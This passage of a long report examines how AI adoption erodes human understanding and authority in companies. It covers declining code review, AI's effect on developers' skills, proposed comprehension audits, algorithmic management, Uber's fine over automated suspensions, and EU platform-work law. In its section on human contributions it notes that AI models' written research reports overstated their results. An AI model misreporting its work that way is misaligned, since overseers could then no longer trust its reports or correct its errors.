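| Ordinary accounts, no AI detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI detected | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.4 |
| Fleet accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Reviewers kept up with the number of pull requests from ordinary accounts. They reviewed AI-assisted ones somewhat less often, but that difference disappears when projects are weighted by regular contributors instead of merged pull requests. Across all three groups, the monthly counts imply that review coverage fell from 76% to 69% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Almost all of the decline came from the few dozen fleet accounts, whose share of merged pull requests tripled to 15%. Without them, coverage would have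 stayed at about 77%.

Even that decline may partly reflect which projects were in the sample. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study, people still reviewed about 44% of the fleet accounts' pull requests in June 2026. The very low rates come mostly from projects that were new or had been less active.

The fall in comments per line is harder to explain away, because it occurred in all three groups and was about as large in the repositories that had been active throughout. Most of it came from the growing size of pull requests. The same monthly counts imply that the average reviewed pull request from an ordinary account received about 1.1 comments in June 2026, about a quarter fewer than the 1.45 it received in early 2024. Over the same period, the average size of these pull requests grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600, or 770 where the study detected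 AI.

Comments per line may have fallen for reasons other than worse review. The line counts include automatically generated files, where nobody would expect comments, and automated reviewers may have caught the simple mistakes first. The comment counts also exclude comments in review summaries. Still, Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research that linked participation in code review to fewer defects after release, so the decline is at least worth investigating.

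The comparison between AI-assisted and other code is weaker evidence than the trend over time. The study could detect AI only when a tool left a trace, such as a signature in the project's history, and it found traces in about 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026. Much of the code in the "no AI detected" row could have come from tools that leave no trace, which might be one reason the comment rates for the two kinds of code have converged.

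In these projects, the share of pull requests that were reviewed stayed mostly steady, but reviewers gave each one less attention. A company that tracked only the share of pull requests with an approval would have missed most of the change.

### What developers learn when AI helps them

Both the reviewer and the person who submits the code are supposed to understand it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects the submitter's understanding. They randomly assigned 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete programming tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used a Python library that was new to all of the developers, who afterward took a quiz on it without help.

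Participants who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Scores seemed to depend on how developers used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding, or relied on the AI to find their mistakes, typically scored below 40%. Those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, close to the group without AI. But the developers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway, and there were only a few people in each usage pattern.

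The experiment covered a single short session with an unfamiliar library, so it doesn't show that experienced engineers forget systems they already know. Its assistant answered questions in a side panel instead of working alone for hours. An agent that does the whole task would give its user even less reason to read the code. Catalini and colleagues assume that people gain expertise by doing the work. In this experiment, participants gained less expertise when AI did part of the work, even though they were present throughout and accepted every line.

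### What people still contribute

There is also evidence against this. AI might review its own code well enough that people need to understand less of it. People also still do much of the thinking that coding agents cannot do.

The strongest evidence for AI review comes from Anthropic, where Claude now reads every proposed change to the codebase before it merges, however much code is produced. Claude would have caught a third of past bugs, all of which the company's engineers had missed. Anthropic does not report how often Claude raises false alarms, each of which takes up an engineer's time.

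Engineers also correct Claude less often now. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a session counts as successful if a copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. A session could therefore count as successful whether the engineer checked the work and found nothing wrong or never checked it. The rise probably reflects better code, since the models improved a great deal over those months, but less checking would also raise the figure.

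People's advantage over AI is clearest in deciding what to try. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task.

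The models' written reports also overstated their results, so a manager who read only the reports would have thought the research was going better than it was. Human judgment about which results to believe is therefore worth little unless somebody checks the experiments behind them.

Agents do much better when the goal is fixed and easy to score. In an Anthropic project published in April 2026, a team of agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

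Anthropic also tested models' judgment within a project. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. These models could correct some human mistakes but did not yet match good human decisions.

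According to Globaia's summary, METR's assessment of Anthropic found that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping researchers. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year.

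For now, people at these companies still set the direction. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a tiny share of its agents' output, and that people decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Making these decisions doesn't guarantee that people understand what the agents produce, which is also true on the engineering-first route.

### Comprehension audits

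Bodkin and colleagues propose to test that understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, an independent expert questions the people responsible for a piece of research or engineering, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The piece might be a new dataset, a change to how the company trains its models, or an experiment and its conclusions, and it might include hundreds of pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result has to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did.

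The auditors prepare and choose what to examine without telling the team. They then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice so nobody has time to cram. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or compose answers. The auditors ask what the team understood when it approved the work, not what it has learned since.

Every important aspect of the work needs someone on the team who understands it, but no one person has to know everything. The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process the team followed, and must know the results well. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can.

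The outcome determines whether the work may continue:

| Outcome | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Pass | The work continues, perhaps with recommendations. |
| Conditional pass | The team must fill a less critical gap by a deadline, and the auditors check that it has. |
| Failure | Development pauses, along with every release that depends on the work, until the team demonstrates that it understands. |
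| No meeting held in time | The limits for a failure apply until the meeting takes place. |
| Repeated failures, or one in a critical system | The unit may not release anything. It withdraws affected releases and adds safeguards. |

A team can appeal, but the limits stay in force while it does. Managers are not allowed to punish anyone for a failed audit, because people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to hide what they didn't know.

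In one of the proposal's two fictional examples, an audit finds a problem that ordinary review missed. A team has built a system that tests different versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, colleagues reviewed every pull request, and all the automated tests passed. The team's leader explains the design well, but says that a test run that stops early would drop out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could have won, nobody knows whether one ever did, and the team fails the audit.

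In the other example, an engineer analyzes an odd result badly but can explain what she did and recognizes the flaw when questioned. Her team passes, because the audit tests whether people understand their work and leaves poor scientific judgment to the recommendations. Comprehension audits would therefore leave a good deal of bad research in place.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors could examine only a small part of a company's work, so Bodkin and colleagues rely on sampling. Suppose that a share f of all contributions would fail. A randomly chosen one passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)^n. To have a chance d of finding at least one failure, auditors need

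n = ln(1 − d)/ln(1 − f)

audits, rounded up. If f is 25% and d is 99%, the formula gives just over 16, so they need 17. Other values give:

| Share that would fail | For a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Because the audits are a random sample, the number needed hardly depends on how much the company produces. Even if output doubled, 17 audits would still be enough to reveal that a quarter of the work had no one who understood it. Audits therefore suit the engineering-first route well, since the volume of code causes much of the trouble there.

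The audits are much better at detecting widespread loss of understanding than rare gaps. If only 5% of contributions would fail an audit, there would be a 42% chance that all 17 audits found no failures. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore select contributions both at random and by warning signs, such as a team's output tripling while its review comments decline.

The formula assumes that auditors recognize every failure they come across. If they recognized only half, a true rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and they would need 35 audits instead of 17. It also assumes that failures are independent. Failures would probably cluster in teams that rely heavily on agents, so 17 audits spread across a company would reveal more than 17 in one department.

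### Cost and adoption

Bodkin and colleagues estimate the time needed for a pilot of 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding a problem that affects a tenth of the work. Two outside auditors working full time would need about three months. The pilot would take roughly 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. Each audit would take the auditors about 45 hours and the staff about seven.

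For a company with thousands of employees, this is very little. The number of available auditors could be a tighter limit, because they need the same expertise as the people they question. Being 99% sure of detecting a 5% failure rate takes 90 audits. At 45 hours each, those would keep about eight auditors busy for a quarter.

The audit itself would be a smaller burden than its effects on other work. Engineers would have to spend time understanding code that they could otherwise merge at once, losing some of the speed they gained from using agents. A failed audit would also delay every release that depended on the work. OpenAI's experience suggests that the company could still use some of its resources during such a pause. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power that Astra used in the affected kind of training fell by 59% in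 a week. Other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. Shifting resources this way would reduce the company's losses from a failed audit, but it could also move them to projects that people understood no better.

No company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature, and the pilot they propose would not have the power to stop any work. If the pilot found few gaps, that could mean staff understood their work or that the auditors had asked the wrong questions, and its results would not show which.

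Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic plans for them to verify its safety practices and monitor its published measurements. The promises don't include testing whether staff understand their work. Neither company has named a level of automation at which it would slow down, although both publish figures on how fast automation is rising.

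Competition is the obvious reason for a company to hold back. A company that stopped work after a failed audit would lose time to rivals that never held an audit, just as a board that insists on check-ins loses time in Critch's story. Auditors who depend on a company for payment or access would have reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge both problems and hope regulators will eventually require audits by accredited outsiders whom the company does not choose.

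A binding requirement could also affect whom companies lay off. After an expert leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would give those who continue the work about two months to regain an understanding of an important system. A company that had replaced all its engineers with agents would have nobody to explain at the meeting what the agents built, so it would have to keep enough engineers to do that.

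## What happens to human authority where AI manages

Companies were using software to assign shifts and rate workers long before language models could write code. Algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors or evaluates people's work or decides on pay or discipline, therefore provides the best evidence about human authority on the management-first route. Most of this evidence comes from the lowest levels of companies. At higher levels, there are many announcements about AI executives and directors but little record of what these systems decide.

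### Advice, approval and direction

How much authority a manager keeps over a decision depends largely on what happens if she does nothing.

| Level | What the software does | If the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Supplies information or a recommendation | Nothing changes |
| Approval | Prepares a complete decision for her to sign | The decision waits |
| Direction | Decides, or instructs staff, by itself | The decision takes effect |

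Software could warn a restaurant manager that Friday looks busy, draft Friday's roster for her to approve, or send the roster straight to the staff. The same restaurant might let software direct the roster but only advise on dismissals, so the levels apply to decisions rather than to whole companies.

### How common management software is

For the widest survey, *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 tools to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

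| Share of firms using | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruction tools | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring tools | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation tools | About 90% | 35% | 11% |

More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms provided at least ten of the 15 tools. But the definition is broad enough to include tools that collect data about workers without processing it, so an electronic time clock might make a firm an adopter. The OECD notes that the tools need not use AI. Software for scheduling, tracking location and timing work is older than language models, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes the same point about algorithmic management in general. The tool that judges the content or tone of calls and emails is probably the most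 likely of the 15 to use a language model.

The published rates don't separate the three levels. A firm whose software drafts rosters and a firm whose software issues them both count as using a tool to allocate schedules. The managers' answers suggest that many of the tools only advise or prepare decisions. About 60% said the tools had improved their decisions, partly by giving them more information and more autonomy. Managers would be unlikely to report more autonomy if software had taken over their decisions. However, the survey could reach only people who still had jobs as managers.

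Firms seem more cautious when a decision could hurt someone. Across the six countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good work and 14% used it to punish poor work. Even so, nearly two-thirds of the managers whose firms used the tools had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. Nearly 90% of managers said their firms had some safeguard, most often written guidelines, but the OECD says more research is needed on whether the safeguards work.

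### When a recommendation becomes the default

A manager can have the right to reject a recommendation and still find it hard to do so. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used in healthcare, finance and management. Software flagged possible problems for the radiologists and other doctors, who made the final decision.

The five bank employees, by contrast, worked under direction from software. An automated underwriting system approved or refused loans, and the employees had to explain its decisions to customers. Even the two who were branch managers had no authority over the loans.

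The five people in the management group included restaurant-chain staff whose shifts came from scheduling software, a recruiting director and a marketing manager. Some of their systems gave orders and others only made recommendations, but everyone had come to be expected to follow the recommendations, so in practice they were close to orders. Lee and colleagues call the general problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers still answer for outcomes that software has partly or fully decided. Sixteen interviews can't show how common it is, though the accountability worries in the OECD survey suggest it isn't rare.

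The law firm DLA Piper warns of a similar problem with approvals. A company's policy may say that a person is "in the loop" even though that person has little time, information or practical power to disagree. The company can then cite human review as evidence of oversight even if the review protects no one.

### Experiments with AI managers

The most detailed experiment took place inside the video game Minecraft. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, had 382 players try to make an iron pickaxe within ten minutes. After each of three rounds, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Each player was randomly assigned one of four kinds of manager:

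| Manager | Level | Players rated advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | No AI | 46% | 29 cents |
| A person who saw an AI recommendation | Advice | 31% | 26 cents |
| AI based on rules that people had defined | Direction | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos | Direction | 1% | 11 cents |

The people who received advice used the rule-based AI's recommendations. Their share of "advanced" ratings was about a third of the way from the unaided managers' share to the AI's, and the average pay they gave was about a quarter of the way. Neither their ratings nor the pay they gave differed significantly from those of unaided managers. They seem to have kept most of their real authority, but there were only 52 of them, and group averages don't show how often each person rejected a recommendation.

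The workers' reactions are more worrying. The rule-based AI cut average pay by about 40%, yet players showed no clear loss of motivation or sense of fairness. Players felt unfairly treated when human managers rated their skill lower than the players did themselves. They reacted less strongly when the rule-based AI did the same, and Dong and colleagues think this is because people see less disrespect in an impersonal system's judgment. But the AI trained on videos cut pay by about 60%, and players who worked for it found their treatment less fair and lost motivation.

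Directors learn about problems inside a company partly through complaints. If staff object less when software underpays them, a board that relies on that software loses some of these warnings. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the players could not talk to one another or to their managers and the session lasted only about 40 minutes. Employees have months to compare their pay and organize.

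Earlier experiments disagree about how people respond to AI managers. In a 2024 field experiment on MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs, *AI and jobs* reports no significant difference between AI and human management in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to continue. Yet people surveyed in the same study strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. In five other studies, some with a live manager based on the early language model GPT-3, participants felt they had lower status and reported more negative emotions. These experiments measured how people felt and worked under an AI manager, so they provide little evidence about whether people would overrule one if they could.

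### Software that suspends drivers

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms provide the best-documented cases of direction. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for the way its software had deactivated drivers' accounts. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, no human took part in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud or in temporary and permanent suspensions for low customer ratings. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* lists needless detours to raise a fare among the things the software treated as fraud.

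Uber is appealing. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that its policies include human review. It also said that in 2021 only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings. The two sides disagree about how much authority the software had, but Sterling does not report that Uber denied using software to suspend drivers temporarily.

Uber's managers still had authority over the rules. They could presumably have lowered the rating at which a driver lost access, or switched the system off. But if the regulator is right, nobody judged individual cases. Although Uber remained answerable for its software, holding it to account took a long time. The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022, French drivers complained in 2020, and the fine came in 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, adds that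 three earlier Dutch fines against the company are also unresolved.

Mistakes may be common in such systems. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or almost one in six of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures give regulators a reason to collect the companies' data. They can't replace that data, because they come from workers' own accounts and were gathered by a group that campaigns for stronger protection.

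Some errors occur because the software lacks relevant information or does not use it. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. A human supervisor might have made the same decision, but would have had to hear why the rider was absent.

### Companies that cut managers and cited AI

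Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, has gone furthest in describing a company without middle managers. It cut about 4,000 jobs, or 40% of its workforce, in February 2026 (Payments Dive). Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said the company went from exploring the cuts to making them within three weeks (Fortune, 2026). At the end of March, Dorsey and the investor Roelof Botha explained the plan in an essay, which Munis (2026) described as predicting the "complete extinction" of middle management.

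Dorsey and Botha argue in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* that managers exist mainly to pass information up and down. Block's staff work remotely and leave a record of almost everything they do, so AI can maintain a "world model" of the company that shows what people are building, what is holding them up and where the money is going. Three kinds of staff remain: specialists, people responsible for a particular problem, and "player-coaches" who do technical work and help colleagues develop. A person responsible for a problem might have 90 days to reduce the number of merchants leaving Square, with full authority to take staff from other teams.

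The plan combines all three levels in ways that the job titles don't reveal:

- The world model mostly advises. It gives specialists the context that a manager used to give them, and they make their own decisions.
- An "intelligence layer" directs part of the business. It might notice that a restaurant is about to run short of cash, put together a loan and offer it, without any product manager having decided to create that loan.
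- When the software cannot put together what a customer needs, the failure becomes a proposal for what to build next. Dorsey and Botha don't say whether a person must approve each proposal, so this could be either approval or direction.

They leave ethical decisions, new situations and the most dangerous choices to people. That helps only if people learn that such a choice has come up. Without middle managers, people would have to learn this from the world model, or from player-coaches and specialists who spoke up.

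All of this is a plan. Dorsey and Botha say that Block is in the "early stages" and that parts of the system will probably break before they work. The 4,000 job cuts came first and are well documented, but they don't show that AI was doing the work of the managers who left, or even how many of the people who left were managers.

As both head and chairman of the company, Dorsey is still answerable for the result. People Matters' *Block co-founder Jack Dorsey envisions AI replacing middle management in future workplace* identifies Botha as the board's lead independent director. Independent directors are supposed to question executives' plans, and it is harder to question a plan independently after helping to write it. The essay does not discuss how the board would check the information it gets from the world model.

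Amazon shows how uncertain the link with AI can be. When it announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, it mentioned both AI and the need for fewer layers in its message to staff. Days later, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and attributed them to the company's culture. Amazon had also told its teams a year earlier to reduce the proportion of managers. The cuts are evidence that Amazon has fewer managers, but they don't indicate that software has gained authority there.

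### AI executives and directors

Several companies have given AI an executive's or director's title. In 2014, the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. The law did not recognize VITAL as a director, and the firm treated it as an observer that analyzed possible investments. In 2024, Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company openly gave its AI system an observer's seat without a vote, so its role, like VITAL's, was advisory.

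The Chinese games company NetDragon went further in 2022 by naming a "virtual humanoid robot", Tang Yu, as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. But the company also described Tang Yu as an analytical tool to support decisions, which again sounds like advice. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in 2025 that its system would have a vote on the board. This would give the system more than an advisory role, but it could not decide anything alone because several human directors also vote.

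Minutes showing that a board changed its mind because of an AI, or overruled it, would be much better evidence of the AI's authority than its job title. Judged by how often people follow it, a scheduling program with no executive title may have more real authority than an AI "chief executive" that answers questions at meetings.

### What company law protects

Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a human being. British law requires at least one human director. A company in either place can use AI as much as it likes to prepare decisions, but it must have someone whom shareholders can elect and courts can hold responsible.

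The rule is less explicit about executives. Delaware's corporate law does not repeat the words "natural person" in its section on officers, but software presumably could not hold the office itself because it has no legal personality. Even so, a human chief executive who signs whatever the software proposes satisfies the law as well as one who studies every proposal.

Directors also have a duty to monitor the company. Under the rules Delaware's courts have developed since the *Caremark* case of 1996, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious problems to them, and they must not knowingly ignore what it reports. In 2019, the state's supreme court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board appeared to have had no system for monitoring food safety. A lower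 court held in 2023 that officers have a duty of oversight too.

This duty would make it risky for a board to drop its check-ins and put nothing in their place. But it would probably not stop the gradual loss of authority that Critch described. An automated executive could send the directors a long, punctual report every week, with every serious problem it had recognized at the top. The directors would have a reporting system and would not be ignoring it, but they might still have no independent way to find out what the report had missed. Courts have also made it hard to win cases over breaches of this duty, because they want to punish bad faith, not poor judgment.

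Company law therefore protects formal authority (the right to decide) well, but it does much less to protect real authority. Formal authority is still worth having, because a board that becomes suspicious can dismiss its executives or hire outside experts without first regaining the right to do so.

### What European labor law protects

European law intervenes lower down, in decisions about individuals. The EU's general data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. The Dutch regulator applied this rule to Uber. A decision can fall under the rule even if a human signs it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency whose scores lenders relied on heavily. A bank employee had formally refused a loan, but the court looked at real as well as formal authority. It held that producing the score could itself count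 as an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) sets more specific rules for platform work. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does comparable harm. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override them. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and, if they ask for a review, must receive a written answer within two weeks.

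This means a person must at least approve the most serious decisions, rather than leaving them to software. Protecting overseers' jobs is also a sensible way to help people who have the right to disagree but fear the consequences. Software may still direct much of the daily work, such as who gets the next delivery and what it pays, as long as the platform explains the system and reviews its decisions when asked.

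Only four of the 27 EU countries wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of December 2, 2026, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to a Hungarian report by Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

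On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that don't. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay on a whistleblower protection law. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country has adopted it, so until then workers in the other countries have the data protection law and their existing national laws.

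The directive would not affect most of the management-first route even if every country had met the deadline. It covers only digital labor platforms, which organize paid work at a customer's request, at least partly through a website or app. An ordinary manufacturer that let software direct its staff would fall outside it. The decisions that matter most in Critch's story, such as choosing a supplier, setting a production target or building a factory, would also fall outside it because they are not decisions about individual workers. Neither the directive nor the data protection law requires a human to make them.

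Human approval of a suspension doesn't guarantee much by itself either. Suppose a platform's software proposes 1,000 suspensions and 450 of them are mistakes, close to the proportion in the Texas survey. If a reviewer with a few minutes for each case catches only 20 of the mistakes, 430 drivers wrongly lose their income even though a human made every decision. The platform's records might show nothing unusual until the drivers appeal. Regulators could detect the problem by comparing how often reviewers reject the software's proposals with how often appeals succeed. A reviewer who rejects 2% of proposals may be working with excellent software or may be approving cases without reading them, and a high rate of successful appeals would suggest the latter. The directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, but it doesn't require them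 to publish either rate.

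## Which route current AI adoption resembles, and why

In late 2026, AI adoption at software companies resembles the engineering-first route much more than the management-first one. At most other companies, AI mainly helps people write, sell and look things up, which fits neither route well.

This judgment rests on four tests. A production web should start in the work where companies use AI most, where AI acts with the least human approval, where it reduces the need for people, and where companies feel they must keep up with rivals. In Critch's stories, one kind of work meets all four tests, but in real companies different kinds of work can meet different tests.

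### Where companies use AI most

Programming makes up a large share of Claude's use. In one of Anthropic's Economic Index reports on how people use Claude, with data up to early June 2026, computing and mathematical occupations accounted for roughly 30% of usage but only 4% of American jobs. Management accounted for 4% of sessions and 7% of jobs. Relative to employment, people used Claude about 13 times as much for computing as for management.

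Managers seem to use Claude mostly for tasks other than management. They made up 23% of the Claude users Anthropic surveyed for the report, but management tasks were only 5% of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer service, by February 2026, up from 3%. Anthropic (2026) traced the increase to analysis, such as preparing investment memos, and to answering customers' questions, neither of which involves directing staff.

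These figures probably overstate coding's share of all AI use, because Anthropic's customers lean toward programmers. The company also has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary, as Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out. Survey results vary greatly depending on who is asked. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, more than nine in ten organizations use AI to help with coding, but only 18% of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI in any business function.

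*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the Census answers of about 117,000 businesses that responded between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 52% used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development, and 41% for IT. Management therefore seems slightly ahead of engineering. But each firm counts equally in these percentages, whether it is a two-person shop or a bank. A shop owner who asks a chatbot to tidy up a business plan might count as using AI for strategy, and such a small firm may have no IT work to automate. Only about one in ten of the businesses surveyed responded, so the answers may also misrepresent the rest.

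Executives don't spend much time with AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because only the executives' average includes people who don't use AI at all.

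| Measure | Engineering | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Claude use compared with US employment | 30% of use, 4% of jobs | 4% of sessions, 7% of jobs |
| Share of AI-using US firms that use it for this | 41% (IT) | 45% (strategy and business development) |
| Average weekly use | 20 hours (Claude Code users) | 1.5 hours (senior executives) |

Engineering leads in how heavily people use AI, but the share of firms that use AI for each purpose is about the same.

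### Whether office work came first

Sales and marketing tops the Census list, ahead of both engineering and management. When workers use generative AI, 85% of firms say it is for writing or editing, half say it is for searching for information or technical help, and 47% say it is for analyzing documents. This could mean that AI is entering companies through ordinary office work, as in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, where a company automates purchasing, scheduling and customer service long before management.

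However, real companies have started with different office work, namely work that produces text. American firms are least likely to use AI in sourcing, production and distribution, which include the purchasing and logistics that are automated early in that story.

Most of this use is also shallow. Two-thirds of AI-using firms told the Census Bureau that AI only helped people with their tasks. Of the firms that had used it to replace tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. In Critch's stories, by contrast, users find that the first assistant can do almost all of their work.

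Customer service may be the exception. Anthropic found that automated help with payments and billing was a common use of its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software. Managers on the engineering-first route still know which customers are unhappy, but if customer service were automated early, they would have to rely on the software for that information.

### Where AI acts with the least approval

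People give coding agents a lot of freedom over how to do a job but much less over what the job is. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led Claude to take about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Anthropic had an AI model identify the decisions and who made them, so the percentages are approximate.

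People also give coding tools more freedom when the work isn't code. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kind of task. A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth with Claude in the chat and office products, but only one instruction in Claude Code. A company that adopts a coding agent may therefore get used to giving AI more freedom in its other work.

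Business use of the API is highly automated as well. Anthropic reported that in September 2025, 77% of it involved handing over tasks with little human input, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. By February 2026, the automated share of API use had dropped sharply. The news site PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified, so the drop probably doesn't mean that companies took back control from the software. On Claude.ai, the share of conversations in which people worked with Claude rather than delegating to it rose only from 52% to 53% in three months.

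Management software can act with even less approval than coding agents, but over a narrower range of decisions. According to the Dutch regulator, Uber's software suspended drivers without anyone judging their cases. With a coding agent, a person has usually at least chosen the task. By this test, current adoption resembles the engineering-first route for complex work and the management-first route for some simple, repeated decisions about workers.

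### Whose jobs have changed

AI has reduced hiring much more than it has caused layoffs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. About two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two had eliminated jobs and laid people off, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Nine had cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Such cuts may lead to job losses that don't count as layoffs at the companies making them.

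Junior engineers seem to have lost the most ground at Anthropic itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that, since early 2025, their share of new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and their share of staff in technical departments from 21% to 14%. This matters for oversight because junior engineers would later become experienced reviewers. Companies can help junior staff keep developing judgment, as law firms in the *Working with AI* interviews do by having junior lawyers review AI's drafts alongside senior ones.

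Nationally, the change is smaller. American high-tech employment has fallen by about 134,000, or 4.5%, from its 2023 peak of 2.97 million, according to official data on the website Live in the Future. The decline began well before coding agents came into wide use, so AI can't explain all of it. The data also cover an industry rather than an occupation, so they include managers at software companies and leave out programmers at banks.

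Companies blamed automation for 38,579 American job cuts in May 2026, a monthly record. But a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and Amazon explained its cuts differently to staff and investors.

The Census survey asked firms how AI had affected their employment over the previous six months. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 2.0% of firms said last winter that AI had reduced their workforce, 2.3% said it had increased it, and the rest reported no change. The information sector, which includes software publishing, had the most change. Bonney and colleagues also found that job cuts were more common at firms that used AI in more business functions or invested more in it. Use by individual workers made no significant difference once they accounted for those two factors.

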